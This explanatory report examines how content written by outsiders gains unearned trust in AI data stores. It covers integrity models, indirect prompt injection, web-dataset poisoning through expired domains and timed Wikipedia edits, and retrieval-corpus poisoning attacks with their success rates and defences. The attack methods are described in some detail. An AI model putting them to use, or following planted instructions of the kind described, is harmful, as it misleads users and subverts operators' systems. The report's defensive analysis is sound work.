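# Ownership mistaken for trustworthiness in AI data pipelines and oversight

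## Who controls a data store and who wrote what is in it

Organisations that build or run AI systems depend on stores of data such as manuals, customer messages, chat logs, ratings and test questions. An organisation normally controls its own stores, meaning it can keep, change or delete the data and restrict access to it. But the author is whoever determined what the content says, and for much of this data that person is outside the organisation. The ownership error is inferring that content is sound because a trusted organisation controls the store that holds it.

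A company with an archive of support tickets, for example, pays for the database, decides which employees can log in, and can delete every record. Its contracts probably call the tickets company data. But the body of each ticket is whatever somebody typed into a web form. That person may have a broken router, misremember what an agent promised on the phone, or want to see how the company's software responds to a hidden instruction. All these tickets sit in the same table behind the same access controls. A support agent who opens one knows that a customer wrote it and reads it accordingly. Software that copies a paragraph from the archive and passes it on may not include the fact that a customer wrote it.

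### How AI systems use stored text

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A company can use its ticket archive with such a model in several ways.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input for use in its answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as old tickets paired with the replies agents sent. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people judged better. Their judgements, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers, are called preference data. Evaluation measures a model against an evaluation set, which consists of questions, reference answers and scoring code. The questions could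 be a few hundred closed tickets.

Each use gives outsiders an opening for prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and plants the instructions in content that the model will read later. The model then follows them as if its user or operator had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

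Data poisoning means planting content in a dataset or corpus so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present, so tests without the trigger will miss it. Researchers usually report the strength of these attacks as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker intended.

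All of this requires only a write path, which is any route by which a person or program can add or change content in a data store. The company deliberately created one when it built the ticket form, so no one has to break in.

### Control, authorship, integrity and truth

Content has integrity when nobody has shaped it without the authority to do so. This property is narrower than general soundness and easy to confuse with related ones. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines the related terms separately. Its "data owner" is the organisation with final statutory and operational authority over the information. The definition does not specify who wrote it. "Data integrity" means that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authority or by accident. According to a usage note, the term covers neither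 the trustworthiness of the source nor the information that the values represent. "Source integrity" is trustworthiness that derives from the data's sources and handling. "Correctness integrity" refers to accuracy, though Shirey warns that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined.

A single ticket can rate differently on data integrity, source integrity and truth. Suppose a customer writes that the latest firmware drops the connection every hour. The archive holds exactly what the customer submitted, so data integrity is intact. The source is a stranger, so source integrity is low, but the claim may still be true. Conversely, a memo from the finance director can give the wrong tax rate even though the right person wrote it and nobody has changed it since.

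A customer has the right to decide what their own ticket says, but not what the company's refund policy is. A sentence in the ticket can therefore have integrity as a record of a complaint but lack it as a statement of policy, so whether a stored item has integrity depends on its intended use. Kenneth Biba made a similar reservation in the founding document on the subject, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. He started from the integrity of persons, where crediting someone with integrity means expecting them to behave consistently by some standard, without judging how good that standard is.

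### What control can establish

A company that manages its archive properly can find out much of what happened to a ticket after it arrived. It can list the accounts with permission to alter the ticket and produce logs of which ones did. It can check whether the text has changed by comparing it with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed on the day the ticket came in. If the ticket turns out to be harmful, the company can delete it, which it cannot do with a page on somebody else's website.

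Even these assurances have limits. Shirey notes that a data integrity service can only detect and report changes, since preventing them would take an error-free system to which no malicious user had access. The list of permitted editors is also less restrictive than it looks. The MITRE report examined Multics, a time-sharing operating system of the period, in which anyone who could modify a directory could grant themselves or others access to everything beneath it. Biba concluded that where users come and go quickly and share a lot of data, access lists offer "only limited protection against improper modification".

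Secure storage does not protect data from changes made before it is stored. *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* described this problem in systems that combined carefully verified storage with ordinary commercial software for editing and display. The commercial software could alter data before it went into the verified store. Some developers replied that they had always known about the problem, but the paper's concern was that buyers might not know about it.

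Control of a data store can only show what has happened to data since it arrived. If a ticket came in at 9.14 on Tuesday, flawless custody shows that the archived text is the same as the text received then. If the text was false or hostile when it arrived, it still is. The likely result is what Shirey calls deception, in which an authorised party receives false data and believes it.

Controlling a data store lets the company collect more information about what is in it. For example, the company can require customers to log in before filing a ticket and store the account name with the text. Such records are called provenance: where an item came from, who wrote it, and what anyone has done to it since. But being able to create these records doesn't mean the company has done so. Even if they show that a ticket came from account 40718, they don't show that what the customer wrote is true.

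### The minimum rule

Biba distinguished direct sabotage, in which someone writes to a protected file, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program uses data or code that someone untrustworthy prepared. Biba compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poisoning the victim's food. Access permissions address direct sabotage, but according to the MITRE report, addressing indirect sabotage requires knowing at each access both the ultimate source of the information and the path it has travelled.

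Biba's answer was to give every item and every program an integrity level, written here as i. The levels form an ordered scale. Biba borrowed the military classes Confidential, Secret and Top Secret and ranked information by the damage that unauthorised modification could do, where the original classes ranked it by the damage from disclosure. The report set out several policies on this basis. In the one called the low-water mark, two rules do most of the work:

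- when a program p reads an item s, the level of p becomes min(i(p), i(s));
- p may modify an item x only if i(x) ≤ i(p).

A program that has read several items therefore stands no higher than the lowest of them, and it can write only to items at or below that level. Biba proved that the result holds along a chain of any length. If information can travel from one item to another through any sequence of programs that read and then write, the level of the last item is at most the level of the first. For an item x with sources s, where the program or person that produced x counts as a source too, this comes to

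i(x) = min i(s), taken over all sources s of x.

Strictly, the theorem says "at most", and the equation gives the highest level that x may have. The ownership error puts a different quantity on the right-hand side:

i(x) = i(D), where D is the store that holds x.

The sources have dropped out, and a stranger's text and the finance director's memo come out equal if they share a database.

Biba acknowledged in the report that the minimum rule, or low-water mark, had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads one low-integrity item loses the right to write to files it needs for its job, and only a restart restores it. One variant lets programs write anywhere but lowers the level of whatever they modify. Careless use then reduces everything to the lowest level, and the variant reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them. Another option, strict integrity, forbids a program to read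 anything below its own level. Under that policy, an assistant running at employee level could not open a customer's ticket.

The two remaining alternatives are more practical for a company. The audit version of the low-water mark blocks nothing and computes for each item the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. A program may read a stranger's ticket and use none of it, so the computed level may be too low, but Biba noted that closer analysis of what the program actually did can refine it. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed, programs may read anything, and each program is responsible for validating what it reads. A company that gives an AI assistant a fixed service account and lets it read tickets and edit internal pages has in effect chosen the ring policy and left the validation to a language model.

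### A ticket becomes a wiki page

A scale could have three levels: 0 for an unknown outsider, 1 for an employee or a program the company runs, and 2 for the department responsible for the subject. A customer files a ticket saying an agent on the phone told them that refunds above 500 euros need no manager's approval if the customer quotes the order number. The ticket has level 0.

Overnight, a summarising program reads this ticket together with the finance department's refund manual, which has level 2, and updates a page on the internal wiki. The page now contains the line "Refunds above 500 euros need no manager's approval if the customer quotes the order number." The program has dropped the words "an agent told me", as summaries often do. The page history shows the summariser's service account as the editor. Only employees and company software can edit the wiki, so a reader who judges text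 by where it is stored gives the page level 1. A month later, an employee uses the wiki page and the manual to write a training guide for new support staff.

| Item | Sources and their levels | Level by the minimum rule | Level if the wiki page takes its level from the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | ticket 0, manual 2, summariser 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training guide | wiki page, manual 2, employee 1 | 0 | 1 |

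In the training guide's row, an assessor can apply the minimum rule correctly, taking the lowest of 1, 2 and 1, and still get the wrong level because the wiki page's figure was already wrong. The only mistake was made when the text moved from the archive to the wiki, and careful work later cannot recover the information lost in that step.

Level 0 is harsh for a page that may consist of forty lines from the manual and one from a ticket. The remedy is to label each line instead of the page. The MITRE report made the general point that enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy. Software can carry these labels along automatically, but only if somebody attached them first.

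A line at level 0 may still be true. The agent may have said it, and it may be the policy. Someone in finance can check the line against the actual rules and record their approval. This is an endorsement, a deliberate, recorded decision to raise the trust given to an item after checking it. The low-water mark only ever lowers levels, so a company that wants endorsements must add them. In the wiki example, the line's level rose because it moved, and nobody in finance had looked at it.

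### Earlier versions of the same mistake

Security engineers had met this problem in several forms before language models came into use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the best-known account, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and a user who had learned the billing file's name entered that. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

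Hardy looked for a faulty component and found none. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

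The wiki page follows the same pattern, because the wiki accepts the edit on the service account's authority although a customer chose the words. David C applies Hardy's idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable". Developers can properly fix SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command, because a database can keep commands and data apart by design. A model receives a single stream of tokens with no such boundary, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and advises developers to use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. The post also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. This is very nearly Biba's low-water mark for programs, and it has the same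 drawback. An assistant that has just read a customer's ticket may do only what a customer may do, which rules out much of what a company would want an assistant for.

*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, by the security firm TrendAI, tests the support-desk case by simulating a software company whose AI agent reads incoming tickets from a database and posts replies to a comments table. A single ticket was enough to make a dormant software flaw usable for stealing credentials, and the ticket's author needed no account on the database. The firm has products to sell, and the simulation does not show how common such set-ups are.

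Websites that publish their users' posts have a closely related weakness, stored cross-site scripting. A user submits a comment that contains a small program, and the site saves it. When another visitor opens the page, their browser receives the comment from the site's own address and runs the program with whatever access it grants to the site. MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns describes the malicious script as sitting in the application's data storage "as valid input". OWASP's *Testing for Stored Cross site scripting (OTG-INPVAL-002)* rates this as the most dangerous type of cross-site scripting and warns that any web application that lets users store data is potentially open to it. The standard defence is to encode users' text when the site outputs it, so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Cross-site scripting of all types nonetheless headed MITRE's *2025 CWE Top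 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. Developers repeatedly forget that other people wrote text in their database, even though they have a dependable fix for cross-site scripting, and they have no such fix for language models.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a network security guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an approach that grants no implicit trust to devices or user accounts solely because of where they are or who owns them. The older practice was to defend the perimeter of a company network and trust whatever was inside. The guideline compares the inside to an airport departure area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint counts as safe. It recommends making such zones as small as possible and checking each access request close to the resource requested. Ownership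 can still matter, since a company's own laptop can carry credentials that justify more confidence than a visitor's.

Applying this to the ticket archive extends what NIST wrote. The guideline is about devices, accounts and requests for access, and it covers data mainly as something to protect from unauthorised reading and editing. A company could follow every tenet and still have its fully authenticated assistant fetch a stranger's instructions from a properly secured database. The principle carries over well enough with "item" in place of "device", so that an item's presence in a company's store is evidence only about its history since arrival. But Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes from their tenets, because an organisation cannot impose internal policies on outsiders. The ticket form is such a process. The company cannot control what strangers type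 into it, so any check has to happen on the company's side, when the text enters the archive or when software reads it back out.

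## How outside content enters a controlled store and loses its origin

Besides ticket forms, text enters a company's stores through email, scheduled copying from public websites, purchases from vendors, and models that have read outside text. In every case, the company controls the text once it arrives. The table shows who controlled it before then, who wrote it, and what check it usually goes through on the way in.

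| Write path | Who controls the text before it arrives | Who writes it | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form or ticket | The sender | Customers, applicants, anyone who finds the form | A login or spam test, limits on length and file type |
| Email | The sender | Anyone who knows the address | Spam and malware filters, authentication of the sending domain |
| Scheduled copying | The website's operator | The site's staff and its users | A list of approved sites, sometimes an automatic quality filter |
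| Purchase | The vendor | The vendor's staff and contractors, or strangers whose text the vendor collected | A contract and a look at a sample |
| Generation by a model | The company | The model, drawing on whatever it has read | Often only a check of the format |

Most of these checks don't examine the content of the text. Email authentication confirms that a message came through a server approved by the domain's owner, so a stranger can easily pass by using their own domain. A malware filter looks for harmful programs, not false statements about refunds. A contract gives the buyer legal recourse. Reading a sample does examine the content, but it can easily miss planted records. If 250 records in a million are planted, a buyer who reads 500 at random has about a 12% chance of drawing at least one, and must then recognise it as planted.

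Outside content is easiest to overlook in text from a company's own model, because a company account writes that text, as with the summariser's wiki page. The same applies when an agent browses the web and saves its sessions as training data. This exposes the company to environment poisoning, in which an attacker plants text for the agent to find.

### From a comment box to a training set

One write path can also feed into another. A stranger comments on a gardening blog through the blog's own form, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects the page, and a vendor sells the collected pages to a company. The company has a contract with the vendor, but the vendor doesn't know the commenter exists.

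Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get from the web page into a dataset. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open datasets for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% carried comments. On their own copies of such pages, the researchers swapped real comments for planted ones and ran the software that reduces a web page to plain text, and 71.9% of the comments survived. The filters used for Dolma 3, one of the open datasets, then let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

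0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%.

Earlier research found that 250 planted documents could be enough to create a backdoor. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 186,000 pages to plant that many, and about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. The real effort is probably greater, because archived pages do not show what defences a site has against automated posting. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

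The filters score the article and comments on a page together, so good text around a comment helps it pass. In one trial, Graf and colleagues used a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page passed.

Advertisements also put strangers' words on other people's pages, but they rarely enter the archive. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots there, because a browser fetches an advertisement only when somebody opens the page. The archive's crawler skips that step, though it wasn't designed to do so to protect training data.

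### Pages that change after approval

Many datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. This spares the maintainer the cost of storing the images and the legal risk of republishing them. But the image at an address can change after the maintainer sees it and before a user downloads it, and usually nobody compares the two versions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning.

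The simplest way to change what an address delivers is to buy the domain. Owners in effect rent domain names and lose them when they stop paying. In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired. Expired domains had hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, and 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million captioned images. Not all of these domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. Another list, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the early domains had already expired.

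To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and kept a log. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of ten targets and keeping the original captions. A model trained on this copy gave the intended wrong label to six of the ten target pictures. In a second test, they tried to get harmless pictures flagged as indecent and succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

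The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC3M, an older list of 3.3 million images, the one domain that matched the pattern belonged to a reseller who used it to show advertisements.

Their other attack, front-running, suits somebody who can change a page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Training datasets do not read the live site, though. They use snapshots, which the Wikimedia Foundation then took of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software needed nearly a day and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate from the previous run when it would reach a given article:

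time now ≈ start of this run + (time last run − start of last run).

Most predictions of when an article would be copied into the snapshot were right to within about half an hour. An attacker edits the article shortly before then, and the snapshot keeps the edit permanently even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues combined their prediction errors with 18 months of edit history and estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. In other languages the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots ran more predictably. The researchers edited nothing, and they expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes the same weakness in a support chatbot that copied forum threads on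 a schedule and kept them after their authors had deleted them.

### What maintainers have changed

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image with its address. A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can feasibly match with a different file. The user's software computes the hash of each image it downloads and discards the image if its hash differs from the published one. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

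The hash check also rejects harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who insists on a match loses more than 60% of the images still available. Websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons, and a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the change was one of these or an attack. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. When reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is absent, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, treats lapsed domains as a current risk.

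Hashes don't prevent front-running, because the planted edit is part of the official snapshot and the snapshot's hash is correct. The researchers suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes.

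Wikimedia has since rebuilt its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, recommends a new export as more stable and ends the mid-month run, but does not mention poisoning. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new software reads from a stored table of page histories, so the 6.5% estimate does not apply to it. But the foundation has no plans to remove the older job that produces a file of current articles. Users can also subscribe to a stream of every change through Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. A copy maintained from this stream has no snapshot for an attacker to target, but unless the subscriber delays the changes, it will contain each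 piece of vandalism until the correction arrives.

### Names that change hands

Buying an expired domain works as an attack because people and programs keep trusting a name after its owner has gone. The 2025 ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's AI agents also relied on a lapsed domain. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), by two researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research group, found the same weakness at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

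Programs request a model from Hugging Face by author and title. In the researchers' invented example, a dental company publishes a model as DentalAI/toothfAIry. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. If someone does so and uploads a different model called toothfAIry, every program that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry will receive the new model.

After a deletion, requests fail until somebody takes the name, so users may notice a problem. They get no such warning if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name. Programs keep working even after DentalAI's account is gone. Once an attacker registers the abandoned name, the redirect stops and programs get the attacker's model without any interruption.

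Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offer customers catalogues of models, many of them from Hugging Face. In both catalogues, Saraf and Balassiano found models whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered an abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to their own machine. When they deployed the models, the code ran on both platforms. Google had marked its catalogue entry as verified, but the verification applied to a name that someone else could now register. They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names that anyone could re-register.

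Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an owner and blocked them from deployment. The wider problem remains for Hugging Face and its users. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a specific version by its commit identifier, or to copy the model into storage they control. A copy preserves any harmful code the model contained when it was copied, so they recommend scanning and verifying the model first.

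### Where an author's name disappears

Ordinary processing can also remove the record of a text's origin, even without an attacker. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail*, their survey of provenance, that developers usually keep this record in metadata, separate fields that describe the text. Software that copies only the text omits those fields.

Suppose a user called marta_k posts on a public forum for router owners: "Switching off the firewall stopped the drops for me. Only leave it off for a minute while you test." A router company copies the forum every night for its support assistant.

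| Stage | What the company's software has | marta_k's name |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A thread by forty people, with dates and profiles | In its own field, with a link to the profile |
| Plain text | The words of the thread and the page's address | An ordinary line above the post |
| Passages | "Switching off the firewall stopped the drops for me." | In the previous passage |
| Merged article | The same sentence among lines from the manual | Absent |
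| Summary | "To stop connection drops, switch off the firewall." | Absent, with a service account as editor |

When software reduces the page to text, the commenter's name is no longer marked as a name. In a test by Graf and colleagues, a username came through as a bare line above the comment. A human reader would probably guess what it was, but a commenter can type similar lines into the body of a post. Trail of Bits found that this made it possible to forge whole threads, including the usernames. Before the text is extracted, the page's code may still show where each comment begins and who posted it. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software use this information to filter comments separately or remove them.

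The username is lost when software splits the text. Retrieval systems commonly store short passages instead of whole documents, and here one split separates the username from the sentence below it. Another removes the warning to leave the firewall off for only a minute. The passage may keep the page's address, but the page has forty authors, and the address may stop working if the forum closes or a moderator deletes the thread.

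Merging puts the sentence under the heading "Connection drops", next to text that the company's engineers wrote. A list of sources at the end of the article would no longer show where each line came from. The summariser then removes "for me", the last sign that the sentence described one person's experience.

Planted opinions survive this kind of rewriting fairly well. Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase web pages passage by passage in the style of Wikipedia. Planted claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while planted strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes the planted text that a reviewer would spot most easily and gives many of the remaining claims an encyclopaedic tone.

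If the company trains a model on the finished article, the article's sources become even harder to trace, because a model's parameters do not by default link back to the texts it was trained on. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training a second model on the first one's output adds another layer of unknown sources. The second model could then recommend switching off the firewall even if its developers had never copied anything from the forum.

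## Retrieval corpora: planted documents that look like internal knowledge

Once the router company's software has merged the forum sentence about firewalls into a help article, the support assistant can retrieve it. When a customer asks why the connection keeps dropping, the software searches the corpus and may give the model the advice to switch off the firewall along with lines from the manual. The calculation that selects these passages usually ignores who wrote them.

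### How a passage reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages and converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts that as well and scores each passage by how closely the two lists match. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

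S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)).

Here Q is the question, T is the passage, f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce their embeddings, and Sim measures how close the two embeddings are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. The software keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five.

The scoring formula doesn't include the author, so a sentence gets the same score whether a stranger or the finance director wrote it. The company could store an author field beside each embedding and answer questions about refunds only from the finance department's documents. But according to *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), standard deployments generally treat whatever they retrieve as trustworthy. In effect, they give every passage the same level of trust as the store that holds it.

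Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that scores each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the candidates. Some search systems also consider a passage's origin at this stage. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an authority score that depends on the category of the source site, regardless of the question. Because the score is assigned to the site rather than the writer, a stranger's comment on a well-regarded site presumably gets the site's score.

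Finally, the software pastes the chosen passages and the question into one prompt. It could name the author of each passage, but the effect would depend on the model. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the source with the better record almost every time, yet swapping the sources' records shifted their final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models' choices shifted much more.

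False attributions can make models abandon correct answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions that falsely credited a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. Anyone who plants a passage in a retrieval corpus can add such a note just as easily.

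### What a planted passage has to do

Zou and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) studied how an outsider could make an assistant give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Their attacker can add a few passages to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it, and in the basic version has no access to the model or the search software. For the attack to work, the search must return a planted passage for the target question, and the model must give the target answer with that passage in its input.

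A planted passage has to rank high in the search and lead the model to the wrong answer, and these conditions can conflict. A passage that consists only of the target question scores very high in the search but gives the model no answer to repeat. The researchers therefore combined the target question, for the search, with a false account of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote for the model. They tested each account and had GPT-4 try again if the account didn't produce the wrong answer. On average, this took between one and three attempts. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage reports that Apple's Tim Cook has taken over.

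They tried this on 100 questions from each of three public collections, planting five passages per question in an assistant that retrieved five. The results with Google's PaLM 2 as the model were:

| Collection | Passages in the corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Target answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
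| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 97%, 93% and 92% of cases. The assistant's prompt instructed the model to answer from the supplied passages and didn't identify who wrote them, so the model was following its instructions when it repeated the planted claim.

On Natural Questions, planting the question alone produced the target answer 3% of the time. Planting the false account alone produced it 69% of the time, because the search found the account less often without the question. An attacker can also plant an instruction instead of the false account, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection. *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with prompts adapted from a public prompt-hacking competition.

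Zou and colleagues tested four defences, none of which used information about who wrote a passage:

- Rewording the user's question before the search reduced success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
- Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, did not separate the planted passages from ordinary ones. GPT-4 had written them fluently.
- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, since each planted passage had its own wording.
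- Retrieving 50 passages, of which at most five could be planted ones, still left a success rate of 41% on HotpotQA.

### Why five passages in millions are enough

If the assistant drew five passages at random from the Natural Questions corpus, including the five planted for one question, its chance of drawing at least one of those would be about

5 × 5 / 2,681,473 ≈ 0.0000093,

or one in 107,000. In the experiment, planted passages made up 96% of what the search returned for the target questions, an average of 4.8 out of five.

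Suppose the router company has a corpus of the same size, and an outsider plants five passages through the ticket form. Each repeats the question "Do refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval?" and says that they don't. An employee then asks the assistant that question. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | The planted passages | 0.93 to 0.90 |
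| 6 | Refund section of the finance manual | 0.84 |
| 7 | A ticket about a late refund | 0.71 |
| 8 | Wiki page on travel expenses | 0.66 |
| 9 onwards | The other 2,681,465 passages | Below 0.66 |

The planted passages take all five places, so the model never receives the manual. Millions of passages about routers offer no protection because they score low for this question, and the planted ones only have to outscore the refund section. Zou and colleagues' results support this. They planted five passages per question among 21,015,324 from Wikipedia, a corpus about eight times as large as the earlier one, and still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

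Poisoning is less effective when the corpus contains more correct passages on the same subject. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the PoisonedRAG attack in their own set-up and got a success rate of 62% on Natural Questions. When they added more passages containing the correct answers, the rate fell to 11%. An encyclopaedia may state the same fact on dozens of pages, but a company may well have only one page that gives its refund limit. Internal corpora may therefore be easier to poison than public ones on questions that only internal documents can answer.

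A reviewer who reads 500 passages at random has about a 0.09% chance of seeing one of the five planted ones. Testing the assistant on questions the attacker did not target is little help either. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, the system retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### Later tests and objections

Later attacks need only one planted passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, one version of which presents the wrong answer as an update to older sources. Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack, DenialRAG, mentions the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. If a user asked how many episodes a television season had, the assistant would find a passage that gives 24 and says that the usual figure of 23 counts a two-part finale as one episode.

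The researchers compared these attacks with a one-passage version of PoisonedRAG and with direct injection, which simply pushes the wrong answer. They used only questions that the assistant had answered correctly without an attack. These are some of the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Direct injection | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 50% | 89% |
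| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 54% | 44% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. All four attacks worked more often on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, was the most effective of five defences on GPT-5.2. It cut the success rate of direct injection on Natural Questions from 92% to 9%, but only from 84% to 60% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Natural Questions covers public facts that a model may have seen in training, whereas it can't have seen an unpublished refund limit, so AstuteRAG would probably help less with internal documents. RobustRAG, which gets separate answers from different groups of passages and takes a vote, reduced the same attack to 16% on both models, but voting helps little if most of the retrieved passages are planted.

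Some researchers doubt that published attack success rates apply to working systems, because many experiments store each planted text whole and have no reranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added splitting and reranking, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. *Confundo* (2026) also argues that splitting makes earlier attacks much less practical. Both papers present attacks designed to survive splitting. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 92% of the time, but it assumes the attacker can practise on open-source models similar to the target's search software, which PoisonedRAG's basic version doesn't assume.

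The counting method also affects the rates. Most of these experiments count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response rejects it. Zou and colleagues checked their counts by hand and found only small differences, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports a larger gap. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses contained the target answer, but a judge model found that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine. When the researchers added a defence called TrustRAG, 60 responses still contained the target answer, but the number judged to endorse it fell to 11.

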